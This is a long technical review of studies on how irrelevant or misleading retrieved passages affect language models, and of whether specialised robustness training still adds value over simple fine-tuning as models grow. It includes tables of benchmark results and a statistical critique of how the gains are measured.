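With 270 questions, a 2-point change is only five or six answers. The only firm result, from pooling the two-document and four-document tests, is that hard distractors hurt GPT-5 mini more than random documents did. GPT-5 mini dates from the same month of 2025 as gpt-oss-120b, which lost 16 points on NoisyBench's retrieval tasks, so the smaller losses in newer tests can't all be due to newer models.

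#### When a distractor does harm

A passage that resembles the question distracts models more in some tasks than in others. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, November 2026) compared similar and dissimilar distractors on five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Similar distractors lowered accuracy in mathematics and especially in analogies, where they suggested a rival rule. They did not lower accuracy when the model had to follow a chain of facts, because the names in the question identified the right chain.

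Having the right passage in the prompt can also make a large difference. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, October 2026) used true statements about the wrong year, place or person, such as last year's minimum wage in answer to a question about this year's. It tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer unaided.

The misplaced fact alone made the models switch to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, but only in 0.9% when the golden passage was also present. False statements misled them much more often, in 75.4% of cases alone and 21.0% with the golden passage. The three Qwen3 models had their reasoning mode off, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

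#### Reasoning and size in other tests

Other tests from 2026 give no simple ranking of reasoning models. In *QMFOL* (June 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 on its high reasoning setting and DeepSeek V3.2 declined less than other models when logic puzzles contained up to 20 irrelevant rules. Adding 600 tokens of filler instead of irrelevant rules had little effect.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026) tested open models on puzzles with up to 128 irrelevant rules. Qwen3.5 9B and the 20B version of gpt-oss solved every puzzle with 128 irrelevant rules, but the accuracy of a 14B version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64, so neither size nor reasoning ability predicted the result. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (June 2026) found that, on questions about images, reasoning models were consistently more sensitive to distractions than the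 models they were built from.

#### Stable averages and unstable answers

Average scores can also miss some of the effect of noise. If irrelevant text lowers a model's chance of answering one question correctly from 80% to 40% and raises it from 40% to 80% on another, the average doesn't change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang therefore measured the change on each question separately, using 20 answers generated with the made-up words present and 20 without them.

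Distracting context changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by at most 0.9 points on each of four benchmarks. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 10 points, even after correcting for chance. GPT-5.4's average fell by 2.1 points, and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 26. The affected questions differed between models, so a developer could not easily identify them in advance.

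They also found that training can make a model more accurate but less stable. Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 58.5% on MMLU as a base model and 78.5% after the training that turned it into an assistant, but the loss on its worst-affected tenth of questions grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points. In Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, supervised fine-tuning changed accuracy only modestly but made the answers substantially less stable.

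## Robust training on newer and larger models

Specialised training methods from 2025 and 2026 still raise the scores of newer models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Few of the studies include a fair comparison with simple fine-tuning, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement simple fine-tuning would have produced. One study trained 3B and 8B Llama models with the same methods. The 8B model gained more in total, but its extra gain from specialised training was only half as large as the 3B model's.

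### NeuRIT: choosing which part of a model to train

A model should ignore the retrieved passages when a search returns nothing useful, and pick out the answer when it is surrounded by useless text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that built NoisyBench, train these two skills separately in *Where Does Robustness Live?*. Their method, NeuRIT, first looks for neurons that respond to relevant or irrelevant passages. A neuron is a small unit inside one of the model's layers, and its activation is a number that changes with the prompt.

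The search uses 389 HotpotQA questions, each with one relevant and one irrelevant passage. The model sees the question, one of the passages and a proposed answer, and replies YES or NO depending on whether the passage supports the answer. Each neuron then gets an attribution score,

A = (v₁ − v₀) × (average of ∂P/∂v between v₀ and v₁),

where v₀ is its activation with the question alone, v₁ is its activation with the passage added, and P is the probability of the correct reply. The derivative ∂P/∂v measures how much P changes when the activation changes slightly. If a passage raises the activation from 0.2 to 0.8 and the average derivative is 0.05, the score is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03.

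NeuRIT lists the neurons that score highly for relevant passages and those that score highly for irrelevant ones. The first list has 7,380 neurons and the second has 7,036. Since 6,240 are on both, most of these neurons seem to respond to both kinds of passage. NeuRIT keeps 100 neurons that are only on the first list, 100 that are only on the second and 30 that are on both.

Puzzlingly, in the paper's examples for the search, the correct reply is YES even when the passage is irrelevant. If the real data had the same labels, the second list contains neurons that push the model to accept an irrelevant passage, though they may still be good neurons to retrain.

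Training has two stages:

1. Abstention: the prompt contains five irrelevant documents, and the model learns to end its reply immediately. Only the 100 irrelevant-passage neurons change.
2. Extraction: the prompt contains five retrieved documents, and the model learns to write a summary of the relevant parts. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the summaries used as targets. All 230 neurons change, and so do the three whole layers that contain the most irrelevant-passage and shared neurons.

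All the training questions come from HotpotQA, and the tests cover HotpotQA and six other datasets. The table lists the models by release date. Qwen3 has results for only five datasets, so the last column gives every model's gain on those five.

| | Released model | After NeuRIT | Gain | Gain on the five shared datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 59.9 | 65.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 63.8 | 65.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
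| Llama 3 8B | 60.1 | 66.3 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.4 | 68.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 8B (five datasets) | 62.2 | 65.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The gain does not fall steadily from older to newer models. Llama 3 gained slightly more than Llama 2, and the smallest gain was in Mistral 7B, the second-oldest model. The model's family seems to matter more than its age, since both Llamas gained about 6 points and the others between 1 and 4. Starting scores don't explain the differences in gain. On the five shared datasets, Qwen3 had the lowest starting score but gained less than half as much as either Llama.

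Lee and colleagues compared alternative settings, such as the number of layers to train, only on Llama 3 8B, which may have given that model an advantage. They tested no models larger than 14B parameters.

#### Where the gain comes from

To find out which parts of the method matter, they removed or replaced them one at a time. These are average scores for Llama 3 8B on five datasets, a slightly different five from those above:

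| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Released model | 62.1 |
| Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the same summaries | 62.3 |
| Abstention stage only | 61.2 |
| Extraction stage only | 66.4 |
| Both stages, with neurons and layers chosen at random | 63.7 |
| Both stages, training no whole layers | 61.8 |
| Both stages, training only whole layers in the second | 68.2 |
| Both stages, with answers as targets instead of summaries | 66.8 |
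| Full NeuRIT | 68.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same summaries gained almost nothing, which is evidence against the view that simple training is enough for newer models. But this model learned to write summaries, while simple fine-tuning teaches a model to give answers. It gained 2.8 points on HotpotQA, the source of its training questions, but lost about a point on each of two other datasets, so its training did not generalize well. The fairest comparison would be LoRA fine-tuning on questions and answers, since NeuRIT scored 66.8 with those targets, but the paper does not include it.

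The neurons contribute little directly. In the second stage, training the three chosen layers without the separate neurons gave 68.2, 0.3 points less than the full method. In Llama 3 8B, the chosen layers are the last three. Random choices did much worse, so the choice matters, but a developer could train the last three layers without searching for neurons. Without testing that simpler approach, we can't tell whether the search was necessary.

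Much of the benefit depends on which model writes the summaries used as training targets. When Qwen2.5 72B wrote them instead of GPT-4.1 mini, the gain fell from 4.8 points to 1.4.

The finished model also probably doesn't abstain much. NeuRIT raised accuracy on three datasets by an average of 9.2 points when the documents contained the answer and by 3.8 points when they did not. A model that always abstained when the answer was missing would have scored zero on those questions, so NeuRIT must still answer some of them from memory. More of the improvement came from using good documents than from coping with bad ones.

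#### Comparison with other methods

RetRobust averaged 56.1 in the same tests, about 10 points below NeuRIT on Llama 3 8B. Lee and colleagues used a published RetRobust model based on Llama 2 13B, but the difference in base model is unlikely to explain the gap, because NeuRIT also led by nearly 10 points on Llama 2 13B. A more important problem with the comparison is that RetRobust was trained with one passage per question, while the test prompts contained five documents.

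The best competitor was PA-RAG, which combines fine-tuning with training on pairs of better and worse answers. It scored 64.2 on Llama 3 8B, 4.1 points above the released model and 2.1 below NeuRIT. At least two specialised methods therefore improved considerably on the released model, although Ding and colleagues had found that RetRobust, RAAT and V-REx gave it no extra gain.

### PrismRAG: a 70-billion-parameter model

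The clearest test on a large model is *PrismRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025), in which Meta researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on 10,342 examples. About a quarter of the examples contain a deliberately created distractor. The rest teach the model to write a plan for the question, follow it step by step and then answer.

To make a distractor, a language model writes a passage similar to a golden passage but changes the important names, places and dates. It also rewords the question so that either passage could plausibly answer it. For example, if the golden passage gives the score of a football match in Leeds on 4 May, the distractor could give a different score from a match there on 11 May. The question could become "What was the score in Leeds?", and the date it was asked would be the only clue to which match it meant. Each distractor is then rated from 1 to 5 using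 another prompt, and only those rated 4 or higher go into the training set.

The tests use twelve datasets, with 643 questions from CRAG, a benchmark built on web pages, and 100 from each of the others. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of hallucinated (wrong or misleading) ones, so a refusal counts as zero.

| Llama 3.1 70B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Released model | 78.4 |
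| Fine-tuned on answers only | 73.1 |
| STaR (fixed reasoning steps) | 72.9 |
| RAFT | 80.9 |
| PrismRAG | 83.8 |

Kachuee and colleagues gave every method the same source material and the same number of examples. PrismRAG scored 5.4 points higher than the released model and 10.7 points higher than the version trained only on answers, so a specialised method can still do much better than a simple one at 70B.

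That second gap may overstate the benefit of resisting noise. The prompt tells the released model to reason in steps, but training on answers alone taught it to skip them and lowered its HotpotQA score from 93 to 63. Missing reasoning can't fully explain the drop, because STaR was trained on written reasoning and fell to 58. Fine-tuning on artificial examples apparently damaged some of the model's existing skills, and PrismRAG mostly avoided this. PrismRAG led RAFT, which also trains on written reasoning and distractors, by 2.9 points.

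Some of PrismRAG's gain also came from answering more often. On TechQA, a set of technical-support questions, its score rose from 58 to 82. Refusals fell from 21% to 7%, and answers that the automatic checker could not verify fell from 15% to 3%, but hallucinations rose from 3% to 4%. TechQA accounts for 2 points of the average gain. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the score fell from 83 to 71.

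#### The contribution of the distractors

Kachuee and colleagues also trained versions without the distractor examples and without the planning examples. Here are their published CRAG results, in percent:

| | Released model | PrismRAG | Without distractor examples | Without planning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59.1 | 62.1 | 59.3 | 62.4 |
| Hallucinated | 24.9 | 22.9 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
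| Missing | 16.0 | 15.1 | 17.6 | 12.3 |
| Score | 34.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 36.1 |

According to the last row, the distractor examples added 2.2 points, but the last two columns contain errors. In the version without distractors, 59.3 − 23.2 is 36.1, not 37.0. In the version without planning, the three percentages add up to only 97.9. Both problems disappear if the two scores are swapped and the last hallucination rate is changed to 25.4.

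With those corrections, the distractor examples would have added 3.1 points, mainly by increasing correct answers, whereas Kachuee and colleagues credit them with reducing hallucinations. Either figure is small for 643 questions, especially because the model's answers vary from run to run.

PrismRAG's lead over the released model grew with the number of retrieved web pages, which fits better with resistance to noise. The released model's score levelled off after about 10 pages, even though larger sets of pages contained the answer more often.

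### Better retrievers and harder distractors

The benefit of robust training also depends on the retriever, because the wrong passages that better retrievers return are more misleading. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* by combining one golden passage with passages that lacked the answer, which were either returned by one of three retrievers or sampled at random. Passages from e5, the best retriever, hurt performance most for Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with the retrieved ones.

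One of their questions asks when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria, and the reference answer is "Till September". Only the wrong passages from e5 offer the model a believable wrong answer. The top ones are all about Nigeria, and one explains that this wind reaches the south in February and the north in June. BM25, a retriever that matches keywords, returned passages on the Gulf Stream and the climate of the United Kingdom, and random sampling produced a passage about a Catholic church in Ireland.

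This also limits the value of retrieving more passages. On Natural Questions, accuracy with e5 first rose with the number of passages, then levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, it mostly kept rising or fell only slightly, even though BM25 finds a relevant passage in its top 40 results for 73% of questions, compared with 90% for e5.

#### How much a hard distractor costs

To measure how much distracting passages lower accuracy, Amiraz and colleagues scored passages on their 0-to-1 scale, the distracting effect. They call passages above 0.8 hard and those below 0.2 weak. The next table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with a golden passage, and how it changed when they added one hard or one weak passage.

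| | Golden passage only | Weak distractor added | Hard distractor added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | −3.2 | −11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | −0.5 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | −1.0 | −5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | −4.4 | −11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | −2.6 | −10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9 | −5.4 | −11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4 | −2.0 | −8.7 |

Hard distractors hurt the larger models in each family less, but going from 8B to 70B reduces the loss by less than a point. A passage's label depends on the model, so the 70B model's hard distractors are passages that mislead that model. It may encounter fewer of them in practice, which the table would not show.

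Still, the same passages tend to distract different models. The rank correlation between passages' distracting effects on Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B is 0.65, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. A developer could therefore use a small model to find many of the passages likely to mislead a large one.

#### Training on hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues collected hard distractors from several sources. Besides ordinary search and the four sorts of passage written by a language model, they used a search that looks for text close to the question but far from the answer. A retriever represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and this search replaces the question's embedding E(q) with

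E(q) − λE(a),

where E(a) is the embedding of the answer and λ sets how strongly to avoid it. Ordinary search followed by a reranker was the best single source, but it supplied the most distracting passage for only about half of the questions.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions, each with five passages. One training set used the top search results (simple fine-tuning), and another used reranked results. In the hard set, half of the questions had one relevant passage and four hard distractors, and the other half had five distractors. The table shows accuracy averaged over four datasets.

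| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 45.88 | 48.43 |
| Trained on top results | 47.63 | 55.78 |
| Trained on reranked results | 46.20 | 56.55 |
| Trained on the hard set | 52.55 | 58.20 |
| *Gain from training on top results* | 1.75 | 7.35 |
| *Extra gain from the hard set* | 4.92 | 2.42 |
| *Total gain* | 6.67 | 9.77 |

The larger model gained more from fine-tuning, contrary to the second claim about training, but its extra gain from the special training set was half the smaller model's, consistent with the third. Measured against training on reranked results, the extra gain falls even more, from 6.35 points for the smaller model to 1.65 for the larger. This is some of the best evidence for Ding and colleagues' view, though it covers only two model sizes, both small.

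The extra gain may come from how often the hard set lacks a relevant passage, rather than from how difficult its distractors are. Half of its questions have no relevant passage, probably a much larger share than in the top search results, so the model gets more practice at answering from memory. The results fit this explanation. When the test passages lacked the answer, training on the hard set instead of the top search results raised accuracy by 11.4 points for the 3B model and 9.1 for the 8B model. When the passages contained the answer, it raised accuracy by 1.5 points for the 3B model and lowered it by 1.2 for the 8B model. A fair control would match the share of questions with no relevant passage and vary only how distracting the passages are.

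#### Simple training with many passages

Jin and colleagues applied simple fine-tuning on a larger scale, training Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 50,000 examples, each with the top 40 passages from e5. On nine datasets not used in training, the fine-tuned models beat the ordinary chat versions, and their accuracy usually fell less as the number of passages grew. For Gemma and Mistral, the training started from the base model, so the improvement over the chat versions also reflects other differences between the models.

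A comparison on Gemma 2 9B avoids that problem. Adding the 50,000 examples to a set of 200,000 general conversations raised accuracy from 56.9% to 60.3% on Natural Questions and from 71.6% to 74.8% on TriviaQA. Of the two, only Natural Questions was in the training mix, so most of the benefit seems to carry over to new questions. The score on a general chat test fell from 5.9 to 5.6 out of 10.

In a more specialised version, the model explains which passages are relevant before answering. This improved results further, so simple training had not achieved all the possible gains. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training explanations, so some of the benefit may come from learning from a stronger model, as with NeuRIT's summaries.

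The training noise should also resemble the noise in the text the system will retrieve. Gemma did better with Contriever when trained on results from BM25, a retriever of similar strength, and better with BGE, a strong retriever, when trained on results from e5, which is also strong. Training on a mixture of BM25 and e5 results worked best overall. A developer who upgrades the search engine may therefore need to retrain the language model.

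### When only the format changes

A golden document can also cause errors through its format or style. In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025, published at the ACL conference in 2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues changed documents in ways that should not affect the answer. They made the style simpler or more complex, had a language model paraphrase the text, reordered the sentences, converted the text to formats such as HTML, or added a date or web address.

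Their robustness rate is the percentage of questions for which the change does not affect whether the answer is correct. On questions that Mistral 7B could answer unaided, converting golden documents to HTML changed 9.3% of its answers from right to wrong and 3.7% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by 5.6 points, but the robustness rate was 87% because 13% of the answers had changed in correctness. A model that is always wrong would score 100%, as it would on the stability measures that Cao and colleagues used.

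In the Qwen2.5 family, robustness generally rose with model size from 0.5B to 32B, but at 72B it fell for paraphrasing and changes in style and sentence order. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was less robust than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, averaging 85.9% over the five kinds of change compared with 95.2%.

Yang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on more than 30,000 examples in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to give the correct answer for both the original and the altered document. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught it to prefer the correct answer to a wrong one. These are robustness rates averaged over the five kinds of change:

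| Llama 3.1 8B | Wikipedia test | Web search test |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 32.7 | 92.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.8 | 94.1 |
| DPO | 96.9 | 96.0 |

The 65-point gain in the first column is misleading, because Yang and colleagues built that test from cases on which Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had already failed. On the second test, which uses different questions and passages from Bing, supervised fine-tuning gained 1.7 points and DPO gained 3.7. DPO also reduced the share of answers that a change of format or style could flip from 7.6% to 4.0%. Supervised fine-tuning did slightly better than DPO on the familiar material but worse on the new material, so testing only on familiar material would have hidden the advantage of DPO, the more elaborate method.

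## What the cases share, and the problems in calling robust training obsolete

The table below groups the main comparisons by the claim they test. Only two show the extra gain from specialised training falling as models improve, and each involves just two models. All figures are in points.

| Claim | Study | Models | Noise in the test | Result as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained robustness | Mazuryk and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and three others | Unrelated documents | Depends on the prompt |
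| | Cao and colleagues | 11 models, 4B and up | Ordinary search results | Mostly better, with exceptions |
| | *RARE* | Llama 3.2 1B to 90B, Qwen3 4B to 32B | Search results, documents without the answer | Better in Llama, flat in Qwen3 |
| | Kukreja and colleagues | Cerebras-GPT 111M to 13B | One word or sentence | Less swayed by false statements, more by random words |
| | Amiraz and colleagues | Llama 3B to 70B | One hard distractor | Loss falls, 11.1 to 5.9 |
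| | Lee and colleagues (NoisyBench) | Seven reasoning models | Hard distractors | Mostly better, but Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than Flash |
| Gain from fine-tuning | Shen and colleagues | Vicuna 7B to 33B | One distractor | Falls, 12.7 to 6.7 |
| | Ding and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | Ordinary search results | Falls, 44.5 to 14.4, inflated by answer format |
| | Ding and colleagues | Qwen1.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary search results | Falls, 10.1 to 8.3 |
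| | Lee and colleagues (NeuRIT) | Five models, Llama 2 to Qwen3 | Ordinary search results | No trend |
| | Amiraz and colleagues | Llama 3B and 8B | Retrieved passages | Rises, 1.8 to 7.4 |
| Extra gain from specialised training | Ding and colleagues, best of three methods | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | Ordinary search results | Falls, 5.7 to −0.5 |
| | Ding and colleagues, best method | Qwen1.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary search results | Flat, about 0.6 |
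| | Ding and colleagues, RetRobust | Qwen2.5 0.5B to 72B | Ordinary search results | No clear trend |
| | Amiraz and colleagues, hard set | Llama 3B and 8B | Retrieved passages | Falls, 4.9 to 2.4 |
| | Lee and colleagues, added reward | Three models, 4B to 30B | Hard distractors | Flat, about 2 |

PrismRAG is missing because Kachuee and colleagues trained only one model, so their result can't show a trend. However, their specialised method did much better than a simple one at 70B.

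The comparisons are not fully independent, because every training study in the table includes a Llama model or one built on Llama, and most use Natural Questions, HotpotQA or a variant of them. The newest models trained in these comparisons are Qwen3 models from 2025, so they provide no direct evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### Points, percentages and errors removed

The percentage gains that Ding and colleagues report would shrink as scores rise even if training added the same number of right answers. These scores are invented:

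| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| After simple fine-tuning | 40 | 80 |
| After specialised training | 44 | 84 |
| *Extra gain in points* | 4 | 4 |
| *Extra gain as a percentage of the simple score* | 10% | 5% |
| *Share of errors removed* | 6.7% | 20% |

The specialised method produces four more right answers per hundred questions in both models. In the stronger model, that gain is half as large as a percentage of the answers it already got right, but three times as large as a share of its errors.

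Ding and colleagues' main result for TriviaQA holds despite this objection, because the gap between the best and worst strategies shrank by all three measures. As a share of the worst strategy's errors, the gap fell from 14.8% to 6.1%.

Percentages distort the NoisyBench training results much more. In Lee and colleagues' published averages, training with both rewards improved the distilled 8B model by 306% with hard distractors and Qwen3 30B by 6.9%, a ratio of about 44 to 1. The gains in points were 19.3 and 2.8, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The distilled model's harmonic average started at only 6.3, so even a small gain in points would have been a large percentage.

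The share of errors removed can also mislead, because exact match counts some correct answers as errors. Suppose 15 of the newer model's 20 errors above were correct answers in the wrong form. A method that fixed four of the other five would have removed 80% of the real errors, but only 20% of the errors counted by exact match.

### How large a range chance produces

The gap between the best and worst scores is above zero even when every strategy is equally good, because scores vary by chance. This effect can be large on WebQuestions, which has 278 test questions.

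Suppose seven strategies each have a true accuracy of 51%, about the Llama 3 average, and their errors are independent. The standard error of each score is

√(0.51 × 0.49 / 278) = 0.030,

or 3.0 points. According to Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*, the expected range of seven values from a normal distribution is 2.704 standard deviations. Seven equal strategies would therefore differ by about 8.1 points from best to worst. Llama 3's exact-match scores run from 46.76 to 54.68, a range of 7.9.

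The expected range is about 17% of the lowest score, so strategies with no real differences could easily have produced the 16.94% that Ding and colleagues report. The expected range also grows with the number of strategies, from 3.4 points for two to 8.5 for eight. *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) notes that statisticians rarely use the range for estimation or hypothesis testing because of its poor statistical properties.

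The next table repeats the calculation for all four datasets, leaving out golden-only training so that each model has seven strategies.

| Range in exact match | Expected from chance | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Natural Questions | 1.4 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| WebQuestions | 8.1 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| TriviaQA | 1.4 | 7.4 | 6.4 |

On the three larger datasets, both models' ranges are at least twice as wide as chance in the choice of questions would produce, so some of the strategies probably differ. For Llama 3, however, either RAAT or V-REx has the lowest score on each of these datasets.

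#### Shared questions

Assuming independent errors makes the expected range too large. All seven versions answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers every score, and this shared effect cancels out in the differences between scores.

Suppose that for any two equally good versions, one is right and the other wrong on a share d of the n questions. The part of the standard error that affects the range is then √(d / 2n). If errors are independent and accuracy is 51%, d is 50%, which gives the 3.0 points above. If d is 20%, this part of the standard error is 1.9 points and the expected range is 5.1 points. If d is 10%, the expected range is 3.6 points.

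The observed 7.9 points would then be somewhat high in the first case and very hard to attribute to the questions alone in the second. Differences between training runs would widen the expected range further. Ding and colleagues could narrow this down by publishing the individual answers, which would show how often the versions disagree.

If chance explains the whole range of Llama 3 scores on WebQuestions, that supports the paper's conclusion that the choice of strategy hardly matters for this model. But it would also mean this dataset is too small to detect a benefit of a few points.

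### Answers the model already knows

The four datasets date from 2013 to 2019, and their questions and answers are public. A newer model may have been trained on them, or may have learned more facts in general, and can then answer correctly without using the documents.

Lee and colleagues' NeuRIT experiments give an idea of how often this happens. When the retrieved passages did not contain the answer, the released Llama 3 8B still answered 20.4% of Natural Questions correctly, 15.2% of HotpotQA and 17.5% of SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Some of those passages may have given the answer in other words, but most of the correct answers probably came from memory.

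Knowledge of this kind can make the extra gain from specialised training seem to shrink. Suppose a model always answers a share m of the questions from memory, whatever the documents contain, and specialised training adds g points on the rest. The measured extra gain is

(1 − m) × g.

With g = 5, the benefit is 4 points when m is 20% and 3 points when m is 40%. It falls by a quarter even though the training works just as well on questions for which the model needs its documents.

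Memory can also make robust training more useful. A misleading passage can spoil an answer the model knows, so a model that knows more has more to gain from learning to ignore such passages. After NeuRIT training, accuracy when the passages lacked the answer rose to 25.8%, 18.5% and 20.4% on the same three datasets. The training may have recovered known answers that useless passages had suppressed, or it may have taught the model to guess more often.

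The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain. An experimenter could first ask each model every question without documents, then report results separately for the questions it answered correctly and those it didn't. Using questions about events after the newest model's training data ends would be better still.

### One setting for every method

The single learning rate that Ding and colleagues used may suit some training methods better than others. Shen and colleagues found that the effect of the learning rate depended on the kind of fine-tuning. When they trained all of a model's weights, the best rate was in the middle of the range they tried. With LoRA, as the rate increased, performance rose and fell, then rose and fell again.

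Special losses add settings to tune, such as the weight of a penalty. ATM lost its advantage when Zhu and colleagues multiplied its penalty weight by 2.5, so V-REx could also have failed on Llama 3 because its penalty weight, β, was too high for that model. A smaller β might have preserved some of the benefit.

A developer might reasonably prefer simple fine-tuning to a method that needs new settings for every model, but the extra work doesn't show that the method no longer helps. Giving every method the same number of trial runs, scored on separate questions, would measure the benefit for a known amount of tuning.

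In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) took a similar approach to retrieval. They compared two multi-stage pipelines with a simple one that keeps the retrieved passages in their original order, all with the same token budget. The simple pipeline matched or beat the others on multiple benchmarks. This supports Ding and colleagues' general preference for simplicity, though the experiment varied the retrieval pipeline, not the training.

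### Test noise and real noise

A benchmark's distractors stay the same while models improve. Once most models can handle them, training against them will add little to the score, even if better retrievers have made the noise in deployed systems harder to handle.

New ways of using models can add noise as well. Lee and colleagues gave reasoning models tools, such as a retriever and a calculator, and let them work in several steps. The tools improved scores when the prompt had no distractors, but lowered them when it contained random documents, unrelated chats or hard distractors. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the models relying too heavily on the tools' output, so that one misleading result led to further searches that brought in more irrelevant text.

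Benchmark noise can also be harsher than real noise. Cao and colleagues tested models on passages from two ordinary retrievers, up to 100 at a time, and found them more robust than earlier tests with artificial documents had suggested. This may be partly because the passages came from fairly reliable collections, such as Wikipedia and research abstracts. Cao and colleagues note that every system tested on RAGuard, whose misleading passages come from Reddit, did worse with documents than without them.

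Robustness also depends on the task and on how the documents reach the model. In Cao and colleagues' tests, models were less robust when writing long answers to customer-support questions than when giving short factual answers. Presenting the documents as tool output rather than as part of the user's message helped the Claude models but hurt the Qwen and GPT models. A developer therefore can't assume that robustness on short questions with pasted-in passages will carry over to an agent that writes reports.

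### Unnecessary, or already done?

Llama 3 differs from Llama 2 in its pretraining data, its later training and its ability to follow a required answer format, so comparing the two can't show which change reduced the benefit of V-REx. The cause may not matter to someone choosing between released models, but it matters for predicting whether the next model will need robust training.

One possible cause is that developers have moved robust training into general post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Newer models would then still need robust training, but would already have received it.

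Developers' reports provide only partial evidence for this, since Meta's and Alibaba's do not cover the exact models that Ding and colleagues tested. The report on AliceAI's 80B model provides more direct evidence, because irrelevant documents did much less harm after the model was trained on noisy examples. A researcher who saw the model only after that training might conclude that a model of this size hardly needs it.

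#### What scale did for resistance to attacks

Research on deliberate attacks shows how the effect of earlier training can be mistaken for an effect of model size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested how often text designed to cause errors could change a model's correct answers to wrong ones. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most tasks were classification, such as recognising spam.

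Without defensive training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, attacks succeeded nearly always against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, one Pythia model was easier to fool than another that was less than a fiftieth of its size. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size gave no apparent protection.

Training on attacked examples helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. Models that started ahead kept their lead without extending it, and Howe and colleagues concluded that large and small models benefited proportionally.

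One test did show a steady improvement with size. It used the released chat versions of Qwen2.5 and measured whether attacks could make them answer harmful requests they had previously refused. Howe and colleagues believe the trend came from safety training these versions had already received, because larger models learn more from each example. Testing only the chat versions would have made size alone look sufficient for robustness.

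Search noise is a different problem because nobody optimises an ordinary distractor against the model that reads it, so these results can't prove that large models still need robust training for RAG. But every model in Ding and colleagues' comparisons is also a chat or instruction-following version, so it could again be hard to separate the effect of size from that of earlier training.

A laboratory could distinguish between the two explanations by post-training the same base model twice, once with its usual data and once without examples that contain irrelevant text, and then giving both versions the same specialised training. If the second version gained much more from it, that would mean general post-training had been making the model robust to irrelevant text.

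The distinction also matters for unfamiliar noise. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, training carried over better to a slightly different attack in larger models, but it didn't carry over reliably to a very different attack in any model. A model that has learned to ignore irrelevant Wikipedia passages through general post-training may still need training for contracts or medical notes.

### A better test

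A direct test of the third claim would measure the extra gain on each model M:

G(M) = score after specialised training − score after simple fine-tuning.

The experimenter would then fit a line across models from one family,

G(M) = a + b × C(M) + error,

where C(M) is a separate measure of capability. If specialised training matters less for more capable models, b should be negative. A negative slope would not make the training obsolete, though, because an extra gain that fell from 8 points to 5 would still be worth having.

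C(M) could be the released model's accuracy on different questions when it is given only a golden document. It should not be the score after simple fine-tuning. If that score came out a point too low by chance, the model would look less capable and its extra gain would look a point larger, so the gain would falsely appear to decline as capability rises.

#### Trying it on the published scores

The RetRobust results for six Qwen2.5 models allow a rough test, with model size in place of C(M). The table gives the fitted change in G, in exact-match points, for each tenfold increase in size.

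| Simple baseline | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly retrieved document | +0.30 | −0.43 |
| Top result | +0.05 | +0.38 |

On Natural Questions, the extra gain shrinks as models get larger if the baseline is training on random documents, but grows if the baseline is training on top results. Both baselines are reasonable, so the experimenter should choose one before seeing the scores. All the slopes are shallow. Even −0.43 is a drop of only 0.9 points between the 0.5B and 72B models.

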